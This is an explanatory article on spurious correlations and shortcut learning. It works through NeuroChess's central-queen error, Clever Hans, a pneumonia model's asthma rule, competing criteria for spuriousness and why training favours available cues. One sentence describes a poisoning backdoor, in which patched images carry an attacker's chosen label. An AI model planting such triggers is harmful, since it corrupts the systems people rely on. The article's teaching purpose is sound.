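# Spurious correlations and shortcut learning

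## What a shortcut is and why ordinary tests miss it

Shortcut learning is a fault in which a machine-learning system reaches its answers through something that merely accompanied the right answer in its training data. A program that sorts photographs of animals may rely more on the pasture behind a cow than on the cow itself. It will do well when the cow is in a pasture but badly when the cow is on a beach. Statisticians call the link between pasture and cow a spurious correlation. The fault is hard to find because developers usually test a system on examples much like the ones it learned from, and the shortcut works on those.

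Sebastian Thrun's *Learning to Play the Game of Chess* (1995) describes an early case, a chess program called NeuroChess that learned to judge positions from how games ended. Most chess programs of the time combined a fast search through possible moves with a hand-designed scoring formula. NeuroChess took its search from a public program, GNU-Chess, but learned the formula. A final position counted as 1 if White had won, 0 for a draw and −1 if White had lost. For every earlier position, the program trained a neural network towards 0.98 times the network's own value for the position one full move later. Over many games, this passes the result back from the last position towards the first.

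A beginner learns very little from most chess positions. If one side is a queen and a rook ahead, for example, the game is almost certainly decided. Thrun therefore added expert play to the training by having the program follow a grandmaster game from a database for a random number of moves and then finish the game against itself. He printed one complete game to show the program's strengths and weaknesses. The version that played it got about 90% of its training positions from expert play.

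In that game NeuroChess, playing White, moved its queen out on the second move and into the middle of the board on the third. Chess teachers warn beginners against this because the opponent can bring out pieces and attack the queen at the same time. NeuroChess soon had to rescue its queen. It still won, with mate on move 67. But in a series of 2,400 games, with both programs searching to the same depth, a version of NeuroChess beat GNU-Chess only 316 times, or about 13%. Thrun blamed many of its draws and losses on the openings.

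Thrun explains the mistake in a footnote. When a grandmaster puts a queen in the centre, the queen is usually safe there, because a grandmaster who saw danger would have put it elsewhere. Central queens were therefore correlated with winning in the database, and the network learned that correlation without the condition that the queen be safe. This was an easy mistake for the version in the printed game because it had no hidden units, the intermediate layer that lets a neural network combine its inputs. It scored each position with a weighted sum of 175 hand-designed properties. Such a sum cannot express "a central queen is good if nothing can attack it" unless one of the properties already combines the queen's position with its safety.

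He also reported that the fault disappeared when he raised the share of self-play, as it should have if the diagnosis was right. In its own games, the program puts its queen in the centre when the square is dangerous and does badly as a result, which lowers the value it learns to give a central queen. Training took drastically longer, because the program has to search for each move it plays itself, while expert moves are already in the database.

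This is decent evidence, though Thrun gives no counts for it, and he had another explanation for weak openings in general. Values propagate backwards from the end of the game, so the program learns about the opening last. The signal there is also faint. With the factor of 0.98, a position sixty moves before a win has a target of only about 0.30. A faint signal would explain clumsy openings of every kind, but not why the program moves its queen in particular to the centre, which the correlation in the database does explain.

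NeuroChess had a component that might have reduced its early queen moves. Thrun worried that a program learning only from statistical correlations would need many examples of knight forks, in which a knight attacks king and queen at once, to learn that the queen's position mattered and the number of weak pawns did not. He therefore trained a second network on 120,000 expert games to predict the board one move ahead, and used it to estimate how much each property of a position mattered. The program won 316 of the 2,400 games with this network and 239 without it. But it still moved its queen early, perhaps because the second network had also been trained only on expert play.

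A program that learned only from grandmaster games and gave a high value to whatever the winners did could make a more drastic version of the same mistake. Grandmasters occasionally sacrifice a queen when they have worked out that doing so wins. Computer analysis of the sixteen known queen sacrifices by Anatoly Karpov, a former world champion, rated nearly all of them optimal. Losing a queen is disastrous for most players, but in these records it often happens shortly before the player wins. A program that learned this link without the calculation behind it would throw its queen away, because the records leave out the sacrifices that grandmasters considered and rejected.

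### The correlation is in the data, the shortcut is in the model

A model learns from examples. Each example has an input, such as a chess position or a photograph, and a *label*, the answer the model should give for that input. For NeuroChess, the label was a value that Thrun's procedure derived from the result of the game. A *feature* is any property of the input that a model can use, such as the square the queen stands on, the colour of a background, or the presence of a certain word. *Core features* are the ones the owner of the task wants the model to base its answer on. In chess, these would include whether the opponent can attack the queen.

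*Training* adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers fit the labels. In the ordinary form, *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), training looks for the model f that makes the average error on the training examples as small as possible:

(1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of examples, xᵢ and yᵢ are the input and label of example i, and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the answer gets further from the label. The formula doesn't include why a feature helps predict the label. If a central queen lowers the average error, training will use it, whether the queen's position caused the win or just tended to occur when a strong player was winning.

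A *spurious correlation* is a statistical link in the data between the label and a feature that should not decide it. Causal definitions are one attempt to make "should not" precise; for now, it means that the owner of the task would not accept the feature as a reason for the answer. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that a model has learned and that relies on such a correlation, and the *cue* is the feature the rule uses. In NeuroChess, the correlation was in grandmaster games, the cue was the queen's place in the centre, and the shortcut was the weight that the trained network gave that cue.

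People often use "spurious correlation" and "shortcut" interchangeably, which causes trouble in practice. The correlation is in the data, so anyone with the database can find it by counting before a model exists, but finding a shortcut requires an experiment on the model. Of two models trained on the same data, one may learn the shortcut and the other may not. For example, a network able to combine features might have learned that a central queen is good when it is safe, and the correlation in the database would then do no harm. Cleaning the data after training does not change the model, which keeps its shortcut until someone retrains or repairs it.

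*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) gives the best-known definition of shortcuts, as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging test conditions, such as those of the real world. (A benchmark is a fixed set of test examples that researchers share to compare models.) This definition is useful because anyone can apply it with only two test scores, without looking inside the model. It also correctly treats the problem as a mismatch between how a model is tested and how it is used.

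This definition is loose in two ways. First, a model can fail in harder conditions for reasons unrelated to a cue. If a hospital buys a worse scanner, the images lose detail, and even a model that uses the right features will do worse. A drop in accuracy is therefore a reason to suspect a shortcut, but doesn't prove one. Second, a model can rely entirely on a cue without having failed yet, because nobody has tested it where the cue is missing. Defining a shortcut by what the rule relies on covers this case, but is harder to check. NeuroChess illustrates the difference between the two definitions. Thrun reported games won and lost, but not how well the network judged expert positions it had not seen. The correlation he describes makes it reasonable to infer that the network would have judged them well, including those with central queens, but he did not measure this.

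### What a held-out test measures

The standard check on a trained model is the *held-out test*. Before training, the developer sets aside part of the data, often at random, and afterwards measures how many of those examples the model gets right. This catches a model that has memorised its training examples, since memorised answers don't help with new ones. If the test examples are a random sample from the same source as the examples the model will later be used on, the test score is a fair estimate of the later score.

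The guarantee holds only for data from the same source. A random split puts the spurious correlation in both the training and test sets. If Thrun had set aside a tenth of his grandmaster games for testing, a central queen would have correlated with winning in those games too, and the network's mistake would have improved its test score. Problems arise when there is a *distribution shift*, a change between the conditions of training and the conditions of use. NeuroChess caused such a shift as soon as it chose its own moves, because it then reached positions that no grandmaster would have allowed.

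Suppose a task has two equally common labels and a cue that agrees with the correct label 95% of the time. If a model learns to follow only the cue, its accuracy equals the rate at which the cue and label agree, so it scores 95% on held-out examples from the same data. The same model scores 50% on data where the cue is unrelated to the label, and 5% where the cue points to the wrong label 95% of the time.

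Real models seldom follow one cue alone, so two more rules are useful for comparison. Suppose the core feature is clear in 80% of examples, where it always gives the right answer, and blurred or hidden in the other 20%. A rule that uses only the core feature guesses on that 20% and gets half of them right, so it scores 90% whether or not the cue holds. A mixed rule uses the core feature where it is clear and the cue elsewhere. In the held-out test, where the cue matches the label 95% of the time, the mixed rule scores 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.95 = 99%, provided that the cue is equally reliable in hard and easy examples.

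| What the model goes by | Held-out test (cue agrees 95% of the time) | Cue random (50%) | Cue reversed (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue only | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Core feature only, guessing when it is hidden | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Core feature when visible, cue when hidden | 99% | 90% | 81% |

The rule without a shortcut scores lowest on the held-out test. A developer who picks the model with the best test score will pick the mixed rule, and one choosing between the other two will pick the rule whose accuracy collapses when the cue stops working. ERM favors the same choices because it also ranks rules by average error on data in which the cue works.

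The mixed rule also shows that using a cue is not always disastrous. When the cue becomes random, the mixed rule does no worse than guessing on the hard examples, so it matches the pure rule's 90%. It does worse than the pure rule only when the cue starts to predict the wrong answer. In both cases, however, the developer can no longer trust the 99% figure.

Collecting more test data of the same kind will not help. The standard error of a 95% score (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 examples and about 0.07 with 100,000, so the larger test only measures more precisely how well the model does while the cue holds. The smaller test already contains some evidence of the fault, because the cue disagrees with the label in 50 of the 1,000 examples and the cue-only model gets all 50 wrong. But the 95% average does not distinguish these examples from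 the rest, and the developer must already know which cue to sort by to separate them.

### How Pfungst found the cue that Clever Hans used

People used controlled tests to expose shortcuts before computers existed. In the early 1900s, Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher, exhibited a horse named Hans that seemed to do arithmetic, tell the time and spell. If von Osten asked for the date of the Friday after Tuesday the eighth, Hans tapped his hoof eleven times. Public interest led the German board of education to appoint a commission. The psychologist Carl Stumpf assembled thirteen people for it, including a veterinarian, a circus manager, several schoolteachers and the director of the Berlin zoo. In September 1904 they concluded that no tricks were involved.

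They were right that there was no fraud. Hans could answer when someone other than von Osten asked the question. But new questions and new questioners worked like a held-out test. The examples were new, and whatever cue Hans was using was still present in each of them.

Stumpf's assistant Oskar Pfungst, who published his findings in 1907, varied the conditions that the exhibitions had always left alone. He kept spectators away from the horse and questioner. He fitted Hans with blinders, so that in some trials the horse could see the person asking and in others could not. He also arranged for some questioners not to know the answer to their own question. When Hans could see the questioner he got 50 of 56 answers right, or 89%. When he could not, he got 2 of 35, or 6%. (Pure guesswork would not bring him near 50% here, since he could stop tapping at any number.)

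The blinder trials alone don't rule out arithmetic, because the blinders may have upset Hans. But he also failed when he could see and the questioner didn't know the answer, which wouldn't have mattered to a horse that could do arithmetic. He answered correctly only when the questioner knew the answer and stood where he could see them. Together, the two results rule out arithmetic and suggest that he relied on something visible in a person who knew when the tapping should stop.

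Pfungst then watched the questioners and saw their posture and faces grow tense as the taps approached the correct number. At the last tap they relaxed, often with a slight upward jerk of the head. They didn't know they were doing this. To check that these movements were enough to reveal the answer, Pfungst played the horse's part. He asked people to stand on his right and concentrate on a number, then tapped with his right hand and frequently saw the same small jerk as he reached the final tap. Von Osten never accepted the explanation and kept showing Hans around Germany under the conditions in which the cue worked.

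## Deciding which correlations are spurious for a task

Pfungst found that the horse Clever Hans answered arithmetic questions by reading the questioner's posture, a cue that was plainly spurious for the task. In most tasks, it is less clear which correlations are spurious. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) uses the example of sorting photographs into landbirds and waterbirds. Waterbirds appear over water more often than landbirds do, so the background helps predict the label. If the owner of the task wants the model to go by the bird's body, that correlation is spurious. But the owner might want to sort the birds in the same photographs by the habitat they are in, and then the background is the core feature and the body is the distraction.

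Analyzing the photographs alone can't determine which correlations are spurious for a task. Suppose that every photo of a waterbird in a collection shows webbed feet and has a photographer's signature in the corner, and no photo of a landbird has either. In a table of the examples, the columns for feet and signature would be identical, so a procedure that uses only the table has to treat the two features alike. Someone who knows what the classifier is for has to specify that the feet are relevant and the signature isn't.

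The strength of a correlation doesn't show whether it is spurious. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye et al., 2024) defines a spurious attribute as "non-predictive" of the label. Steinmann and colleagues object that a spurious correlation can be perfect, as it is for the signature here.

Statisticians have a stricter definition, under which a correlation is spurious if it comes from chance or from a third variable. Machine-learning researchers rarely use it. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found a causal definition in only 12. The most common complaint, in 126 papers, was that the correlation would not hold in new data. Another 104 called the feature irrelevant to the task, 80 objected to the harm it could do, and 53 said that a human would not use it. (Some papers gave several reasons.)

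These reasons can conflict. Bell and Wang give the example of the tide and the brightness of the night, which both follow the phase of the moon. Neither affects the other, so a statistician would call their correlation spurious. But the correlation is stable, so someone who used the light to predict the tide might do fairly well.

### Correlations in the world and correlations from sampling

Steinmann and colleagues classify spurious correlations by source. A *world-induced* correlation would appear even in a perfect random sample of the world. For example, waterbirds are correlated with water because they spend more time there. A *sampling-induced* correlation comes from how someone collected the data. If the waterbird pictures come from a photographer who signs his work and the landbird pictures don't, signatures will predict waterbirds in that dataset but not elsewhere.

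Collecting pictures from many photographers removes the signature correlation but leaves the habitat correlation as strong as it is in nature. A model that relies on signatures loses its cue as soon as it is given images directly from a camera, while one that relies on water will keep doing well on most birds but fail on a duck in a car park.

People also put correlations into data on purpose. An attacker can add pictures with a small coloured patch and a label of the attacker's choice, so that the trained model gives that label whenever the patch appears. Model owners sometimes use a similar method as a watermark to prove that a model is theirs.

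Whether a correlation is a feature of the world or of the sample depends on where the model will be used. Central queens were correlated with winning in grandmaster chess, but for NeuroChess, which had to play positions that arose from its own moves, the correlation was a sampling error. The model's owner therefore has to specify the conditions of use before deciding which kind a correlation is.

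### Three causal structures and what breaks them

We can know where a correlation came from without knowing which change in conditions will break it. A diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect helps show which change will.

In the simplest structure, the cue and the label have a *common cause* (cue ← common cause → label). For example, the moon affects both the tide and how bright the night is. Someone can still predict the tide from the brightness when the moon changes, because both change together. The correlation breaks when something other than the common cause changes the cue. Clouds darken the night without affecting the tide, and a zoo can keep a duck on straw instead of water, which changes the background of a photo but not the label.

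A link can also come from *selection*, where the cue and the label both affect whether an example gets into the data: cue → inclusion ← label. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, work out a simple case that fits film reviews. Start with a pool in which reviews containing the word "amazing" are positive half the time. Someone building a dataset draws reviews from this pool, but throws back a negative review containing "amazing" with probability r and draws again. Of the reviews with "amazing" that reach the dataset, the positive share is

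0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

If the collector discards nothing, the share of positive reviews stays at 50%. Discarding half of those negative reviews raises it to 67%, and discarding all of them raises it to 100%. Collecting more reviews in the same way does not lower the share. The correlation no longer holds when the filter changes, for instance when the model starts to receive unfiltered reviews. Gardner and colleagues don't claim that people build datasets this way, only that the result resembles the effect of human bias on data.

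In the remaining structure, the label causes the cue (label → cue). Suppose a model has to detect pneumonia from patient records that include prescriptions. Doctors prescribe antibiotics for pneumonia, so an antibiotic prescription is good evidence of the disease. That link breaks when something other than the disease changes prescribing, such as a new guideline or a shortage. It also breaks if the hospital runs the model before a doctor has seen the patient, because there is no prescription yet.

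A fever is also an effect of pneumonia, and any doctor would want the model to use it. So the direction of causation doesn't decide whether a feature is legitimate. It shows which changes the model's owner should worry about, and the owner can then ask how likely those changes are where the model will be used.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s pneumonia project that shows how a correlation can be sound for one purpose and dangerous for another. The goal was to predict each patient's risk of dying, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. One of the datasets had 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (about 11%) died.

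Neural networks were the most accurate models in a project to predict pneumonia patients' risk of death. But a less accurate system, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than others. Caruana recounts in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the doctors the team consulted thought the pattern was probably real. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk for someone with pneumonia, so hospitals usually admitted these patients at once, often straight to intensive care. This care brought their death rate below the average. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma tend to seek help sooner.

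If the doctors were right, the structure is asthma → intensive care → survival, which is not one of the three above. In that case, asthma did lead to better survival, through the treatment, so a statistician who reserves "spurious" for non-causal links would not call the correlation spurious. The problem is that the hospital wanted to use the model to decide who should get that treatment.

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they get intensive care, that 11% of other patients die, and that 20% of the patients with asthma would die if they stayed at home. An insurer forecasting next year's deaths needs the 5% figure, provided that hospitals keep treating these patients the same way. A doctor deciding whom to admit needs the 20% figure. The model can only predict 5%, because it learned from patients who had already received intensive care. If the doctor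 relies on that prediction and sends patients with asthma home, 20% of them would die. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) similarly says that the original model is correct for actuarial use but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide treatment.

A held-out test would not have caught this, because the test patients with asthma had been through the same intensive care.

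The records also can't provide the correct risk estimate. Caruana and colleagues write that asthmatics have a much higher risk if they are not in hospital, and doctors have good grounds to believe this. But if hospitals admitted nearly all asthmatics, the records contain few untreated cases to measure that risk from. The correction therefore has to come from medical judgement. In a logistic regression, which adds up a weighted score for each feature, someone can change the negative weight on asthma to zero or a positive value. A weight of zero would give asthmatics the same predicted risk as otherwise similar patients, which is still too low if the doctors are right.

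The project chose logistic regression for its planned trial over the more accurate neural networks. The team knew ways to fix the asthma problem in a network, but not what else it had learned. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received more aggressive care, and a network could have learned to recommend sending them home.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a model on the same data that shows each feature's contribution as a graph. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression, with an AUC (the chance that it rates a patient who died as riskier than one who survived) of 0.857 against 0.843. It learned the asthma rule again, and it also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that early and aggressive care explains these patterns too, but they recommend checking this before editing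 the model. That seems right, since a surprising pattern may be a real medical fact.

### Applying the criteria to one sentence

Language researchers have tried to state general criteria for spuriousness. A toy example modeled on one in Eisenstein's *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) shows where they disagree. The task is to label reviews such as "The pizza was amazing" as positive or negative. Half the reviews are positive, and each consists of a subject, "was" or "wasn't", and an adjective. The reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, so 90% of the reviews about pizza are positive. A tenth of the positive reviews and a tenth of the negative ones use negation, as in "wasn't disappointing" or "wasn't amazing".

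Gardner and colleagues propose that no single word should carry information about the label. With two equally common labels, the probability of "positive" given any one word should be 0.5. In these reviews "pizza" violates the criterion, and so does "amazing", which is also positive 90% of the time. They accept this result. A competent speaker knows that "amazing" can turn up in negations and sarcasm, and would not judge a sentence by that word alone. (Their criterion leads to a statistical screen for suspicious words in a dataset.)

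Real text almost never satisfies this criterion. Eisenstein shows that in the toy reviews, "was" and "wasn't" carry no information only if positive and negative reviews use negation equally often. The adjectives carry none only if the share of negated sentences among positive reviews equals the share of plain ones among negative reviews. Both conditions hold only if half of all sentences are negated, and people don't write that way. Gardner and colleagues concede that "amazing" is useful for classifying reviews accurately. Their criterion suits a different goal, testing whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment.

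Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from what happens when the cue changes. Write X(z) for the input as it would have been if the suspected property had the value z. A model f is *counterfactually invariant* to that property if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

Changing "pizza" to "sushi" leaves the sentence positive, so the model's answer should stay the same, but the answer should change when "amazing" becomes "greasy", because the sentence is then negative. This approach matches most people's intuition better, but it requires an analyst to name the properties that should not matter, which Veitch and colleagues treat as a judgement about the particular problem. Some training methods aim directly at invariance to those properties.

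Eisenstein shows that the two criteria can conflict in both directions. The word "pizza" predicts the label although changing it should not affect the label. If half of all sentences were negated, "amazing" would predict nothing on its own, but swapping it for "greasy" would still flip the label. So counting how often words occur with each label can suggest that a correlation is spurious but can't confirm it. He suggests concentrating on words that predict the label in the data but that, according to someone who knows the task, should not affect it.

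Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate features that are irrelevant to the label from features that are needed to predict it but don't determine it alone, using two quantities from the theory of causation. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that replacing a word with another that fits would change the label. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that putting the word into an example with a different label would produce the label in question. For "pizza" both are close to zero, so the word is irrelevant. For "amazing", sufficiency is about 0.9, since the word would make "The pizza was cold" positive but not "The pizza wasn't good". Its necessity depends on the replacement, because "greasy" changes the label and "delicious" doesn't.

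| Criterion | "pizza" | "amazing" |
|---|---|---|
| No single word should predict the label (Gardner and colleagues) | Spurious: 90% positive | Spurious: 90% positive |
| Changing the cue should not change the answer (Veitch and colleagues) | Spurious if the model reacts to it | Legitimate: the true label can flip |
| Necessity and sufficiency (Joshi and colleagues) | Irrelevant: both near zero | Sufficiency about 0.9; necessity depends on the replacement |

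Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its sufficiency, which gives the word "amazing" a value of about 0.1. They admit that this definition, applied strictly, would make almost every word spurious, since context can always interfere. In practice, they suggest treating features with high sufficiency as legitimate.

Their distinction matters most for a word like "not". In the task of deciding whether one sentence contradicts another, "The differential will not grow" contradicts "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time", but wouldn't without the "not", so a good model has to use the word. But plenty of sentences contain "not" and contradict nothing, so a model that predicts "contradiction" whenever the word appears has learned a shortcut. The model should instead combine "not" with the rest of the sentence. When Joshi and colleagues removed such features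 from a model's internal representation, its performance dropped significantly.

The right test therefore depends on the criterion. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes invariance tests, which change something irrelevant and check that the model's answer stays the same, from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that flips the true label and check that the answer changes. An invariance test suits the word "pizza", but applied to "not" it would penalise a model for correctly changing its answer.

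### When context is fair evidence

There is a good case for letting a model use many of these correlations. A sensible birdwatcher who can't tell whether the shape over a lake in a blurred photograph is a duck or a pigeon guesses duck. In the previous section, the mixed rule scored 99% where the cue held, while the rule that ignored the cue scored 90%. Forbidding the cue would lower accuracy by those nine points, with no benefit if conditions never change.

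Requiring correlations to hold everywhere would make every correlation spurious, because, as Bell and Wang point out, any correlation fails under some possible set of conditions. They also found that researchers who appeal to generality seldom say which conditions they have in mind. Invariance can also discard information that is useful in all conditions. For instance, a transcription system should be less confident about a word when the audio has static, but it can't be if its output must not depend on the static.

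*Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Murphy and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to keep using context when its correlation with the label may have changed. The method uses unlabelled examples from the new conditions to re-estimate how often each label occurs with each value of the cue, then adjusts the model's predictions to match.

The arithmetic for the blurred bird shows why this could work. Suppose the two kinds of bird are equally common, the shape favours a landbird by 2 to 1, and the water behind it favours a waterbird by 19 to 1. If shape and background are independent for each kind of bird, the odds are 19 to 2 for a waterbird, or about 90%. In a place where both kinds are equally common over water, the background provides no evidence, and the chance of a waterbird falls to 33%. A model given the new frequencies can produce the right probability in both places.

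This is a strong argument for tasks like classifying the birds, where the owner knows the cue and can watch how its frequency changes. The method also assumes that birds of a given kind on a given background look the same in the old and new conditions. The argument is weaker when the exceptions are people, because a cue can improve average accuracy while making the model wrong about nearly every member of a small group, and those errors continue as long as conditions stay the same. The argument fails in the pneumonia case because the hospital would change the conditions by following the model.

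### What to write down before testing

It is better to write these judgements down before the test results are in, with the help of someone who knows the subject. An owner who waits for the results will be tempted to call a correlation spurious only if it is easy to remove. The pneumonia model shows what useful answers look like.

1. **What will people do with the output, and could that change the outcome it predicts?** Doctors will decide whom to admit. Admission affects survival, so death rates under existing care are not the risk they need.
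2. **Which features may decide the answer, and who says so?** Age and breathing rate may. Doctors have to approve any feature that lowers a patient's predicted risk.
3. **Why does each suspected feature go with the label?** Patients with asthma get intensive care. For chest pain the explanation is only a guess, and someone should check how hospitals treated those patients.
4. **Where and when will the model run, and which links could break there?** It will run before admission, when no patient has yet had the care that made asthma look safe.
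5. **If only this feature changed, should the answer change, and in which direction?** Adding asthma to a patient's record should never lower the predicted risk of leaving that patient at home.
6. **Who pays if the link fails, and how much average accuracy is it worth giving up to protect them?** Patients with asthma could die at home. The project gave up the more accurate neural networks because it could not rule out other errors of this kind.

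## Predicting which cue a model will learn

A list of the spurious correlations in a dataset isn't enough to predict which of them a model will use. That depends on more than how reliably each feature predicts the label. In bird photographs, for example, a network often learns the background even when the background agrees with the label 95% of the time and the bird's body nearly always does.

### Predictivity and availability

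*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. A large patch of blue, for instance, is probably more available than the shape of a beak.

They built artificial datasets in which they could change one property and hold the other fixed. Each example started as two hidden numbers, a core value and a shortcut value. The sign of the core value matched the label 90% of the time, and the sign of the shortcut value matched it 90% of the time or less. They spread both numbers over 100 inputs and made the shortcut more available by multiplying its value by a larger factor, which doesn't change how often the shortcut is right. They trained small networks on 3,200 examples and then tested them on 900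 combinations of the two values, including many where the values pointed to different labels.

Some reliance on the shortcut can be correct here, because two imperfect cues can predict better than one. Hermann and colleagues compared each network with the statistically optimal classifier and counted only the excess reliance as bias. When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied too much on the more available one. When the shortcut was strong enough relative to the core feature, they relied mainly on the shortcut even if it was less predictive. Deeper networks were more biased, at least in the setting the researchers tested, where the shortcut was right 85% of the time and 64 times as strong as the core feature.

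Their theory suggests that a little extra availability may be enough to bias a network toward the less predictive feature. For a wide network with one layer of ReLUs (units that output zero for any negative input), the direction of the bias depends on the product a × μ, where a is the factor that multiplies the feature and μ is the distance of the feature's average from zero, in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04. The weaker feature therefore has the larger product once its factor is about 1.24 times the other's. The derivation assumes that examples vary little within each class and approximates the network's behaviour. It gives only the direction of the bias, which could be tiny at that point.

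The same pattern appeared in photographs. Hermann and colleagues trained the standard image network ResNet-18 on a version of Waterbirds, a benchmark for telling landbirds from waterbirds. They kept the bird 99% predictive of the label and varied how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds shown against the other class's usual background fell much more than it would for an optimal classifier.

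They concluded that the background must be more available than the bird. This was an argument by elimination, since they had no separate measurement of availability in the photographs. They then made the background less available by enlarging the bird or by removing patches of the background or its colour, and accuracy on the mismatched birds rose. This is much stronger evidence, because the theory could have failed the test.

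### Networks that ignore the better feature

A feature may be hard to extract because the rule for using it is complicated. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of training to settle on features that are easy to compute. Many researchers have considered it helpful because simple rules often work well on new data.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested how far the bias toward simple features goes. They measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify examples as accurately as the feature allows. The simplest feature needs one piece, which separates positive from negative examples. For a harder feature, the two labels alternate in seven bands along a line, so the model has to learn a boundary with six pieces.

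In one dataset used by Shah and colleagues, each example had 50 inputs. One was simple but noisy, so it could give the right label only 95% of the time. The other 49 were seven-band inputs, each of which predicted the label perfectly. Without the simple input, networks learned the bands and reached 100% accuracy on test data. With it, the same kinds of network scored about 94% to 95%. To find out which inputs these networks used, the researchers replaced inputs with values drawn at random from other examples. Doing this to the simple input cut accuracy to 50%, while the networks ignored the other 49.

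The networks did worse here even on data from the same source as their training data. A held-out test would show the lower accuracy, but a developer who saw 95% would have no reason to suspect that 100% was possible.

Shah and colleagues also made images by stacking a handwritten digit on a small photograph. One class always paired a zero with a car, and the other always paired a one with a truck. Four standard image networks classified every image correctly from the digit alone, and scrambling the photographs did not affect their accuracy. Yet one of the four, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. Two common remedies, averaging several networks and training on deliberately perturbed inputs, still left the complex features unused in these artificial datasets.

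Outside such datasets, it is unclear how often networks ignore a good feature this completely. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers demonstrated the effect on semi-synthetic data because they lacked a general definition of a feature. In a real photograph of a bird, nobody can cleanly separate shape from colour and count the pieces of each rule.

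### A worked example with two weights

Training can favour a cue even when the core feature is perfect and just as simple. A model with two weights is enough to show this. Let the label y be +1 or −1. The core feature is 1 × y in every example. The cue is 3 × y in 95% of the examples and −3 × y in the remaining 5%, which form the minority. The cue is less reliable than the core feature, but larger. The model computes

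score = w₁ × core + w₂ × cue

and answers with the sign of the score. Multiplying the score by the label gives the *margin* m, which is positive when the answer is right. Logistic regression trains the weights with the penalty ln(1 + e^(−m)), so each step moves them in the direction

average of y × (core, cue) × 1/(1 + e^m)

The last factor is the pull of an example, which shrinks as the model gets that example more confidently right. If both weights start at zero, every margin is zero and every example has a pull of ½. The first step is then proportional to the plain average of y × (core, cue):

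- core: 1
- cue: 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 3 = 2.7

So the weights move in the proportion 1 to 2.7. In the same units, a majority example has a margin of 1 + 3 × 2.7 = 9.1. A minority example has a margin of 1 − 8.1 = −7.1, so the model gets it wrong.

More training repairs this, but slowly. With a step size of 0.1, the weights and margins are approximately:

| Step | Core weight w₁ | Cue weight w₂ | Majority margin | Minority margin |
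|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| 50 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 3.0 | −1.7 |
| 230 | 1.84 | 0.62 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| 10,000 | 6.05 | 0.49 | 7.5 | 4.6 |

The model misclassifies the minority examples for about 230 steps. After that it gets every training example right but still uses the cue. The cue's weight settles near 0.49, while the core weight grows only as the logarithm of the number of steps. At step 10,000, the model would still fail on an example with a reversed cue if the core feature were below about a quarter of its usual strength. The core feature would need more than 50 million steps to count ten times as much as the cue.

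In the limit of endless training, the weights approach the proportions of the *maximum-margin* solution. These are the smallest weights, measured by √(w₁² + w₂²), that give every training example a margin of at least 1. Suppose first that the data contain no minority examples. The only condition is then

w₁ + 3w₂ ≥ 1

and the smallest weights that meet it are w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.3. The cue gets three times the weight of the core feature because it is three times as large, so it reaches the required margin more cheaply. A minority example that turned up later would have a margin of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. Longer training wouldn't help.

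If the data include minority examples, the weights must also satisfy

w₁ − 3w₂ ≥ 1

Adding the two conditions gives w₁ ≥ 1, so the smallest solution is w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, which is the core feature alone. One minority example in a million would be enough to produce this solution in the limit, but it would contribute so little to the gradient at first that training would take far longer to approach it.

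Hermann and colleagues found linear models "relatively unbiased", unlike the linear model in this example, because they used a different kind of data. In their datasets, both features are noisy and the two classes overlap, so logistic regression has a single best solution with finite weights. Making a feature three times as large makes its best weight a third as large and leaves the predictions unchanged. In the worked example, the core feature separates the classes perfectly, so the weights can grow without limit, and the size of the cue affects their values at whatever point training stops.

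### Two ways the data tilt the model

The worked example is adapted from Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They studied why models use a cue even when the usual explanations, a noisy or complicated core feature, don't apply. They found two causes, both from the make-up of the training data.

They call the first *statistical skew*. It is the effect in the table above, where the majority outweighs the minority early in training and later steps are too small to correct this quickly. They prove that the cue's share of the score shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time, and that it shrinks more slowly when the correlation is stronger.

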